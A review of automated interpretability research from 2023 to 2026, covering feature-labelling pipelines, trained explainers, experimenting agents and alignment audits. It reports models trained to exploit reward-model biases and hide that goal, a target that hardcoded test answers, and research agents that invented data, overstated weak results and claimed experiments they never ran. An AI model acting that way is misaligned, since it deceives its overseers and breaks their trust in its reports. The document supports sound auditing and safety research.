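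Anthropic also tested the features' causal effects by steering. When it fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. Nobody had used these effects to write the labels, so they are good evidence for the labels Anthropic tested this way. Huang and colleagues had found almost no such effect for most of the neuron labels GPT-4 wrote, but they tested groups of neurons chosen by score, while Anthropic showed selected examples.

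OpenAI applied the same idea to GPT-4, and *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported a dictionary of 16 million features. At each token, the autoencoder keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the sparsity directly and need no activity penalty. OpenAI judged that simulation with GPT-4 took too much compute to test whether explanations were too broad, so it used a method that needs less compute and writes each explanation as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. A program can check these patterns against any amount of text, but they are poorly suited to expressing ideas like sarcasm.

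### The labelling pipeline

The 2023 scoring method was too expensive for dictionaries of this size. Bricken and colleagues had estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens, one feature and one token at a time, would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. The open-source research group EleutherAI set out to make both labelling and scoring cheap. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) released a complete pipeline and used it on autoencoders for two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

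The pipeline starts by running 10 million tokens of web text through the subject model, in 256-token stretches, and recording which features activate where. This step already loses some features. In the Gemma dictionary with about 131,000 features per layer, 15 per cent never activated on the sample and another 15 per cent activated at most 200 times.

A program then picks 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long, in which the feature is active. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives each excerpt as ordinary text with the active tokens marked, followed by a list of their activation strengths, and writes a short description of the feature. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

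The quality of an explanation depends on which excerpts the explainer is given. When given only the excerpts that most strongly activated one Gemma feature, the explainer described the feature as representing buffers, things that separate or protect. When given excerpts drawn at random across all activation strengths, it added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", which suggests that the feature was responding partly to spelling. This broader description predicted the feature's activity far better. For another feature, the random excerpts produced a vague description about prepositions and articles, while the strongest ones showed a clear pattern about food and leftovers. Random sampling did slightly better on average, and people had to discover this and build it into the pipeline.

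Because features are so rarely active, scoring can be simplified by treating a label as a yes-or-no test of whether the feature activates at all. Paulo and colleagues introduced two main scores of this kind.

In *detection*, a judge (another language model, or a second copy of the explainer) reads the label and a handful of excerpts and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. For the label "days of the week", the judge should accept "Are you free on Monday?" and reject "The bridge closed early".

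In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge says whether the marked tokens fit the label. The judge should accept the first sentence if "Monday" is marked and reject the second if "bridge" is marked.

The main comparisons used 100 excerpts that activate each feature, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 that don't. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5, and labels assigned to the wrong features had a median score of 0.51 on both tests.

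Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. One label, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but such verbs appear in so many sentences that the label didn't help it pick out the sentences that activate the feature. Simulation is stricter than either. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to work out which part of the address would activate the feature.

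Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring with 100 excerpts per feature. Converted to US cents per feature, their figures are as follows.

| Scoring method | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Fuzzing | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one pass | 3.6 | 31.5 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 18.7 | 219.1 |

The one-pass version of simulation needs token probabilities, so anyone using a leading closed model has to pay the price in the last row. Detection and fuzzing are about 30 to 40 times cheaper than that and don't seem to be much less accurate. People rated how well 81 of the labels described particular excerpts, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

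Checking a label by fuzzing cost more than 30 times as much as writing it. The full Gemma dictionary has about 5.5 million features across 42 layers. At these prices, writing a label for every feature would cost about $1,100, and scoring all the labels by both detection and fuzzing would cost about $70,000.

Another weakness is that Paulo and colleagues randomly picked the excerpts that do not activate the feature. The scores therefore can't show whether a feature responds to "the" only in physics papers or to "the" anywhere. Huang and colleagues had found the same gap in OpenAI's test. Paulo and colleagues suggested using excerpts that activate similar features as harder cases.

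The pipeline also includes intervention scoring, which tests how well a label describes a feature's effect on the subject model's output. It adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model writes, then measures how much more likely the label becomes given the altered text. One Gemma feature made the model write words related to reputation, although the text that activated the feature had no simple pattern. Features with low fuzzing scores had a slight tendency toward higher intervention scores. Some features that look meaningless from their inputs may therefore be easy to describe by their effects, and researchers who used only fuzzing and detection would dismiss them.

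### Training the explainer

Also in October 2024, the research lab Transluce returned to describing neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate descriptions for strongly positive and strongly negative activations. They argued that good neuron descriptions help people understand a model's behaviour and avoid the expense of training an autoencoder.

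Earlier projects had prompted a general-purpose model to write descriptions, whereas Choi and colleagues trained a model for the task. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, varying the examples it saw, and used a simulator to pick the best one for each neuron. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the selected descriptions so that it would write equally good ones more often. For the final database, the trained model wrote 25 descriptions per neuron, and the simulator again picked the best.

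Sampling many descriptions of a neuron helps because most of them can miss what it responds to. For example, one neuron in the last layer responds to fragments containing "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB". Four of five sampled descriptions missed this and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. One of them guessed technical documentation and another guessed stability and reliability. The fifth listed the fragments and scored 0.86. The average best score followed a power law in the number of attempts, rising quickly at first and then more slowly. Without training, GPT-4o-mini needed 150 attempts to match the trained version's score after 50.

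The simulator was also a trained model, with only 8 billion parameters. The job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron, including the discarded attempts and their scoring. Choi and colleagues later trained an 8-billion-parameter explainer on descriptions from the database, and it scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini. This explainer was the same size as the model it described, whereas the 2023 explainer was far larger than its subject.

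Four human experts tried the task, and the one who scored highest then described 100 neurons. This expert, an author of the study, was given the same kind of examples as the explainer and could revise each description after seeing its simulation score, averaging about three attempts and 3.6 minutes per neuron. On text that neither had used to choose descriptions, the explainer's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The explainer scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

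The machine outscored the expert, but it had 25 attempts to the expert's three. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it could have learned patterns that people would not recognise as meaningful. When they repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained as a simulator, the machine still led, but by less, scoring 0.38 against the expert's 0.34.

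The rise from OpenAI's average of about 0.15 for GPT-2 to 0.61 cannot be attributed to better explanations alone, because the same descriptions scored 0.38 with the untrained simulator. Choi and colleagues also used a different subject model and a larger share of strongly activating text. It is safer to compare the price with that of human labour. At the expert's pace, describing every neuron in both directions would take about 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work.

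### Where the gains came from

Paulo and colleagues varied one part of their pipeline at a time, so a higher score can be traced to either a better explainer or something easier to explain. These are median scores for Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

| What was explained | Who wrote the label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (the 32 most active per token) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
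| Features, smaller dictionary (16,000 per layer) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Features, larger dictionary (131,000 per layer) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Features, larger dictionary | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Features, larger dictionary | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Features, larger dictionary | A person | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Replacing neurons with features from the larger dictionary added 0.14 to the fuzzing score. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter explainer with one almost nine times its size added 0.06, and using Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person as the explainer added nothing more. Most of the improvement in this period therefore came from researchers finding a better unit to explain, and better explainers stopped raising the score at about human level.

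The similar scores of Llama 3.1 70B, Claude and a person don't show that they were equally good at interpretability. They all wrote one-line explanations from a fixed set of excerpts, and that format may leave little room for a much stronger model to score better than an adequate one. The simulation score, on 100 features, did separate them a little, with 0.36 for the person and about 0.30 for both models. Asking the explainer to think step by step didn't help. It made no significant difference for Paulo and colleagues, and it lowered the scores that Choi and colleagues obtained, perhaps because the descriptions became less varied.

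Price and throughput improved far more than the scores did. Those improvements are important in themselves, because nobody can search a model for unwanted concepts if labelling it takes decades. But as in 2023, language models wrote and tested labels inside a procedure that people had designed. The labels also still left out mechanisms, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge.

Anthropic's work on one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates how much of the interpretation lay outside the automated step. The feature activated on a misspelt variable name in a short Python program. To test whether it was specific to Python, Templeton and colleagues tried the same mistake in C and Scheme, and it activated there too. It did not activate when they put the misspelling in an ordinary English sentence. It did activate on division by zero and invalid inputs, where nothing is misspelt, so "typos in code" was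 too narrow a description. Finally, they forced the feature to be highly active while Claude processed correct code, and Claude produced an error message. When they made the feature strongly negative on code with the bug, Claude predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.

Each of these tests depended on the result of the previous one. The EleutherAI pipeline gave its explainer 40 excerpts once, with no way to obtain further text such as an English sentence with a typo in it.

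## 2023 to 2026: agents that run their own experiments and audits

An interpretability agent can write that sentence itself, run the subject model on it and use the result to choose its next test. This could expose mistakes that random excerpts rarely reveal, such as the wrong "2001" in Huang and colleagues' example. The agent's success depends partly on how well it searches, because it has to suspect a mistake before it can test for it and can try only a tiny fraction of all possible sentences.

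### Identifying a concept by trying words

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested one of the first such agents on more than 2,000 small functions. The researchers had written the functions, so they knew what each one did, which isn't known in advance for real neurons. A thousand functions take numbers, a thousand take strings of letters, and the rest imitate parts of a language model.

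In an imitation neuron, the language model Vicuna-13B classifies whether a word is associated with a chosen concept. If p₁ is the probability that Vicuna outputs 1 (associated) and p₀ the probability that it outputs 0, the neuron's activation is p₁ / (p₀ + p₁). The agent, GPT-4, could test the neuron on any words but was not given the concept. It ran four rounds of tests on one neuron.

| Round | Words GPT-4 tried | Notable activations |
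|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house | car 0.98, all others below 0.002 |
| 2 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, bicycle, airplane | bicycle 0.41, airplane 0.001 |
| 3 | train, bus, boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television | bus 0.98, train 0.13, boat below 0.001 |
| 4 | motorcycle, scooter, helicopter, submarine, spaceship | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54, helicopter 0.001 |

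GPT-4 guessed after round 2 that the neuron responds to transport, narrowed this to ground transport after round 3, and settled on "ground transportation vehicles" after round 4. The concept was road transport. GPT-4's answer was close, but the low activation on "train" was already evidence against it, and nothing in round 4 could distinguish roads from rails. GPT-4 also never tried a word like "motorway", so it had no grounds for limiting the concept to vehicles.

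On one of the numeric functions, GPT-4 collected the right data but misread it. The function drops from 9.7 to 0.7, mostly between x = 4 and x = 8. GPT-4 tried every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at x = 5 and 1.23 at x = 7, but reported that the drop was between x = −6 and x = 0. The 2023 labelling procedure used a formula to evaluate the results, so this kind of mistake could not occur.

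Schwettmann and colleagues scored some answers by running code the agent wrote to imitate the function. They scored the verbal descriptions by asking another model which of three examples fitted the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. These are the success rates.

| Function and type of answer | GPT-3.5 agent | GPT-4 agent | GPT-4 with ten examples, no experiments | GPT-4 with ten examples, then experiments |
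|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, code | 0.12 | 0.33 | | |
| Strings, code | 0.13 | 0.23 | | |
| Strings, description | 0.66 | 0.82 | | |
| Concepts, description | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Facts, description | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Overall, the GPT-4 agent adequately described 52 per cent of the functions. The stronger model had a clear advantage here, whereas a simpler prompt removed most of that advantage in the neuron-labelling comparison by Lee and colleagues. The weakest agents, built on Meta's Llama 2, scored around chance and often made up outputs instead of running the function.

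The last two columns separate the value of running experiments from the value of starting with good examples. The ten examples included two inputs related to the function. Given these examples, GPT-4 did equally well on concepts whether or not it ran experiments. Without them it did much worse, because it tended to start with common words like "apple" and "dog", which give no information about a neuron for arachnids. Experiments did help on functions about facts. Some of these functions have exceptions, such as one that gives the capital of every country outside Asia, and ten examples can easily miss an exception that a few well-chosen queries would find.

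### Agents against human experimenters

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) moved from artificial functions to real neurons in three image models. Their agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to write short Python programs that combine a set of tools. One tool retrieves the 15 photographs that most strongly activate a neuron, providing the kind of starting examples that had helped so much in FIND. Others generate new images from a text prompt or edit existing ones. For example, MAIA can check whether a neuron responds to a bow tie on a child as well as on a pet, or add antelope horns to a photograph of a horse and see whether the activation changes.

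MAIA can also ask a new instance of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier experiments, to describe what a group of images has in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues added this tool to limit confirmation bias, since a model that has already produced the hypothesis "bow ties" may report bow ties in an ambiguous picture.

MAIA labelled 100 neurons in each model. Human experts labelled a random quarter of them with the same tools and instructions, and an older system, MILAN, labelled them from fixed sets of images. To compare the labels, a language model wrote 14 image prompts for each one, seven that should activate the neuron if the label was right and seven that should not. The prompts from all three sources formed a pool of 42 per neuron. Another copy of the language model used each label to pick the seven prompts most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely. An image generator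 turned the chosen prompts into pictures. If a label is good, the pictures from the first seven should activate the neuron strongly.

MAIA's labels beat MILAN's on all three models and were often about as good as the experts'. Pooling the prompts makes the test harder. If one source labels a neuron "trains" and another correctly labels it "trains or dogs", the dog prompts will show that the first label is incomplete. But if all three sources miss the dogs, the pool contains no dog prompts and the test can't reveal the omission. The experts also had to use MAIA's tools, so the result shows parity only at labelling neurons with those tools, not at interpretability research in general. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still needed people to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on too few images.

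Experiments also made each label more expensive. OpenAI had described hundreds of thousands of neurons, while MAIA's evaluation covered 300. Later researchers kept the design and replaced the model inside it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and let the agent write code more freely. *AnyBottle* (2026) still used a MAIA agent to label visual concepts, with a limit of 25 rounds per concept. Other researchers had agents look for features as well as explain them, including Marin-Llobet and Ferrando in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026).

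Running experiments doesn't necessarily raise the automated scores. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes a manual check of 50 Gemma 2 features labelled with EleutherAI's software, in which 38 per cent of the labels had identifiable faults. Some were too broad or too narrow, and some described the input when the feature was about predicting the output. The researchers then built an agent that could test hypotheses, steer the model and revise its label. Its labels matched the software's scores, and human experts' labels scored lower than both. The extra experiments may have added little, but the scores are at least as likely to be the problem, since the software's labels outscored the experts' even though many were faulty.

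### Auditing a model with a planted goal

An audit gives an agent much more freedom than a labelling task does. The agent receives a whole model and has to find out whether anything is wrong with it, so it must decide where to look.

Researchers can measure an auditor's success only if they already know what is wrong with the model, so they plant the problem themselves. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden goal was to get high scores from reward models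 by exploiting their errors. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing about this goal. Three found it. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but an agent can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can measure how often it succeeds. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents, each for a different part of an audit.

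The *investigator* played the same game as the human teams, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and inspecting its features. In one run, it found a feature suggesting that the model recommends bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the model. A single investigator found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. Anthropic therefore ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

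Boyer (2025), in a reading-group summary of the paper, reports that the combining agent started from ten randomly chosen reports and that each run took three to eight hours. If each report had a 13 per cent chance of containing the answer, at least one of the ten would contain it with probability 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75 per cent. The combining agent succeeded much less often. On these assumptions, it often had a report containing the right answer but failed to recognise it, so the agents fell short in judging results as well as in producing them.

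The *evaluation agent* receives a description of a behaviour, such as flattery, and builds a test that measures how often a model shows it. In 88 per cent of runs, the test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Boyer notes that the failures came from three of the ten behaviours (self-promotion, hardcoding answers to software tests and deliberately poor research). Boyer also notes that the agent often planned tests with unrealistic prompts and samples that were too small.

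The *red-teaming agent* holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything concerning, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. According to Boyer, it made two attempts at each of 255 starting instructions and passed on the 60 most concerning conversations for a person to read. The researchers had put the planted behaviours in the target's written instructions, which the agent sometimes managed to extract, so these behaviours were easier to find than a trained-in goal would be. Still, Anthropic used this agent in its audit of Claude Opus 4 before release, and it found behaviours that nobody had planted. The investigator, by contrast, missed subtle problems, such as blackmail, in production models.

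Anthropic found that the investigator needed either its interpretability tools or its search of the training data to win the game. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) later pointed out that the 2025 agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, including the fictional study, but failed with one trained on data that left the study out. The features may have served mainly as another way of searching for the incriminating documents, which would make the result weaker evidence for interpretability. Anthropic also developed the investigator on the same game it was tested on, which could have inflated the success rate.

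### What agents got wrong in everyday research

The interpretability company Goodfire saw weaknesses similar to those in these audits when its staff used agents in their own work. Its *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) reports experience and examples but no success rates. Goodfire's agent, Scribe, runs experiments in a notebook, which keeps code, results and comments in one document and loaded models in memory between steps. Goodfire considered the notebook its most important improvement. An agent that writes ordinary scripts has to reload everything after a trivial error, and it tends to leave many near-identical files that people find hard to check.

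In an early trial, Goodfire gave Scribe a model of DNA, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found a feature that activates on the genes for ribosomal RNA. Goodfire's researchers and their collaborators had already reported this feature in a preprint. Scribe succeeded at an open-ended task, but if its underlying model had trained on the preprint, that could have guided its search. Goodfire also found that agents were surprisingly good at proposing further experiments once they had an initial result.

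The agents were much worse at judging the result. Software has tests that pass or fail, but agents have no such test for whether an experiment is finished or its conclusion is correct. Goodfire's agents tended to be too optimistic. When one could not download a dataset, it invented data showing the trend it expected. Agents described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", or wrote up the one input in a hundred that worked. They also mistook the results of obvious bugs, such as an accuracy of 100 per cent, for breakthroughs. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, also describes agents claiming to have run ablations that did not appear in their code.

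Goodfire's main remedy was to have a second model check the work, during the experiment or afterwards. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire expected many of these faults to disappear as models improved. At the time, though, people still had to verify the results, and their time was the main limit on how many experiments the company could use.

Finished experiments were hard to check, and agents also lacked long-term memory. Much of what a researcher knows about a project comes from conversations and abandoned attempts that nobody wrote up, so an agent may repeat an idea that failed months earlier. Running several agents on the same open question makes more sense in research than in programming. If their results differ, one may be useful, and if they agree, that counts as a replication. The replication is weaker when all the agents run on the same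 model, since they may share its mistakes.

### Reading activations as text

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which takes all of a model's activations at one layer for one token and writes a few short paragraphs describing what they contain. An agent can use these descriptions to study the model's internal state without first working out what hundreds of separate features mean.

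The autoencoder consists of two language models, both built from copies of the subject model. The *verbalizer* receives the activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation z. The *reconstructor* receives only z and produces ĥ, its estimate of h. Training lowers the average squared error, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

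FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

The reconstructor learns by regression, comparing its estimate with the real activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, writing several explanations of the same activation and becoming more likely to write those that lead to better reconstructions. The pair resembles the explainer and simulator of 2023, except that here the score is used to train both models, not only to grade them.

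Without training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because a language model has never been given an activation in place of a word. Anthropic therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and summarize what a model would need to keep track of at the point where each passage stopped. Anthropic first trained the two copies on these summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that the researcher Slava Chalnev had invented the method independently.

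An explanation can score well without being true. It might not even mean what it appears to mean, because the two models could have developed a private code. To test for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

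Many of the details were still false. Given text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were right more often than details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. But false claims about the text stayed about as common throughout training. Anyone can check claims about the text against the original, but the claims auditors most want, about what the model is inferring or planning, are harder to check.

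One check is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

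The method has also helped researchers diagnose a real fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's explanations showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. The researchers formed and confirmed the hypothesis about the data themselves, using the explanations as a clue.

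Such readings take a lot of computing power. Training an autoencoder for the open model Gemma 3 27B took 16 high-end processors a day and a half, on top of the initial training on summaries. The autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so auditors can use it on only selected parts of a long conversation.

### Comparing the audits of 2025 and 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent use the new tool to play the 2025 game against the same kind of target, a Claude Haiku 3.5 model with the reward-model goal. This time the agent could not see the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the goal in 12 to 15 per cent of runs with the autoencoder and in under 3 per cent without it, even when the agent had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe,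 read the autoencoder's explanations at points along the response and found one that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

The researchers trained the autoencoder at the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of another autoencoder, trained at a later layer, included some of the individual biases but not the reward model. A real auditor looking for an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to choose.

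The figures for a single agent were 13 per cent in 2025 and 12 to 15 per cent in 2026. This could mean either no progress or a large improvement, since the later agent had no training data to search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the results are not directly comparable, because they used a different model as the auditor and different software to run it. They also changed the grading to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the earlier rules had undervalued.

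Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built another benchmark, *AuditBench*, by planting 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models in all.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | AuditBench, 2026 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One model with a hidden goal | 56 models with 14 behaviours | A model with the 2025 hidden goal |
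| Auditor | An earlier model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Training data | Searchable | Not available | Not available in the main test |
| Success means | Finding the hidden goal | One of ten guesses is right | Finding the hidden goal, under revised grading |
| Success rate | 13% for one agent, 42% combined | 36% with chat only, 58% with the best tool | Under 3% without the autoencoder, 12–15% with it |

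The 58 per cent is not evidence that auditing had improved since 2025, because an auditor with ten guesses at something as visible as flattery has an easier task than one that must explain the motive behind dozens of habits. Even within AuditBench, where the auditor stayed the same, the success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Across tools, it averaged 51 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a future model with a real hidden goal would resemble.

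Comparisons within each study are more reliable because only the tools change. In these comparisons, natural language autoencoders helped the agent find the hidden goal when it had no training data and when it could search all of it. They did not help when the agent could search only the pretraining data, where the fictional study was easy to find. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in either 2026 study, though they had seemed essential in 2025. They had been trained on different data, which is enough to explain the conflict with Fraser-Taliente's results.

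The best tools in AuditBench had another language model write many varied prompts, then showed the auditor all the target model's responses, without looking inside the target. Without that help, agents often neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for having the target continue raw text, the agent never called it.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents could have relevant evidence without drawing the right conclusion from it. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. One of its features represented the input and output format of competitive programming problems, a clue closely related to this behaviour. The agents asked it generic questions about puzzles and code, but never tried a problem that would have exposed the cheating.

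## 2026: interpretability agents measured against experts and known answers

In 2026, researchers tested whether agents could work out how a model computes, including explaining what its parts do and finding the part that represents a given concept. This is harder than finding a planted goal, which an auditing agent can do without understanding the model's computation. The researchers compared the agents' answers with published human analyses, circuits built from known programs, and features that people had chosen. All three standards had faults, so some of the scores depend as much on the benchmark as on the agent's ability.

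### Explaining six published circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to explain the components of six circuits that researchers had already found. Nearly all the components were attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between tokens.

The best known of these circuits lets GPT-2 small predict "Mary" after text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the published analysis, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. The agent received a list of the heads in each circuit and had to work out what each head did and which heads did the same job.

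| What the circuit does | Subject model | Components | Groups in the published analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the recipient of a gift | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| Names the recipient of a gift | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Predicts an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| Completes an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Recalls the colour of an object | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 |
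| Recalls which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could see which tokens a head attended to, convert a component's output directly into a next-token prediction, or copy a component's activation from one prompt into another. It could run all of these tests on sentences it wrote. After each round, it listed several hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish them. It made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped the components based on the agent's descriptions.

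For one of the name movers, the agent tried verbs other than "gave", reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head promotes the person who is not acting, and does so for human names but not for companies. It also wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim none of its experiments had tested.

GPT-5 scored the explanations by matching each one to the most similar group description from the published analysis. An explanation counted as correct if this was the group the original researchers had assigned that component to. By this measure, the agent looked competitive with the experts but did not match them consistently.

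Haklay and colleagues then gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools and had it write each explanation in one pass. This one-shot version did about as well as the agent. In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 identified concepts equally well with or without experiments once it had good starting examples. The one-shot version of Claude still had experimental evidence, including results from copying activations, so the comparison tests only whether letting the agent choose the experiments helps.

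Under this scoring, an agent gets no extra credit for finding out whether a head works for companies if the head's published description doesn't mention it. Haklay and colleagues consider the ability to test and refine hypotheses an advantage of the agent, but their evaluation could not reward it.

Some of the published answers were also doubtful. One head in Pythia-160M had the label "previous token", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of them.

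The published analysis of the box circuit described 40 heads as fetching the correct object. On 500 examples, 28 of these heads attended most strongly to the correct object less than half the time, and one did so in only 2 per cent of cases. The heads might still fetch the object as a group, but an agent that accurately described one of the 28 could lose marks.

Another problem was that the models remembered parts of the published results. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the gift circuit, without letting it run experiments, it named the three name movers by layer and number and described their role correctly. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because during its analysis it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly did not use the original paper's terms. Claude did not recognise the box circuit,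 but it still guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its experiments on the gift circuit. They showed it

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result,

where α ranged from 0 to 1. If Claude had been reciting the published answer, its accuracy should have held up even at α = 1, when the results contained nothing but noise. Accuracy fell sharply once α passed 0.7, for both the agent and the one-shot version, so both were using the evidence. Below that level there was little change. Claude may have been filling the gaps from memory, or it may have recovered the pattern from the noisy results.

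### Scoring groups by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues proposed a score that needs no published answer. It is based on the idea that swapping two attention heads with the same function should hardly change the model's predictions.

They swapped two parts of each pair of heads separately: the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to (called KQ) and the weights that determine what information it passes on (called OV). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

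distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × [√JSD(KQ swap) + √JSD(OV swap)].

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's next-token probabilities differ before and after the swap. It is 0 if they are identical.

The distances are then used to score a grouping. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

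s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

For example, if a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, then s = 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67. A negative score means the head behaves more like the heads in another group. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all heads. Haklay and colleagues calculated this average for five of the circuits.

| Circuit | Random groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average | Published groups |
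|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Acronym | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Colour | −0.28 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Box | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.17 |

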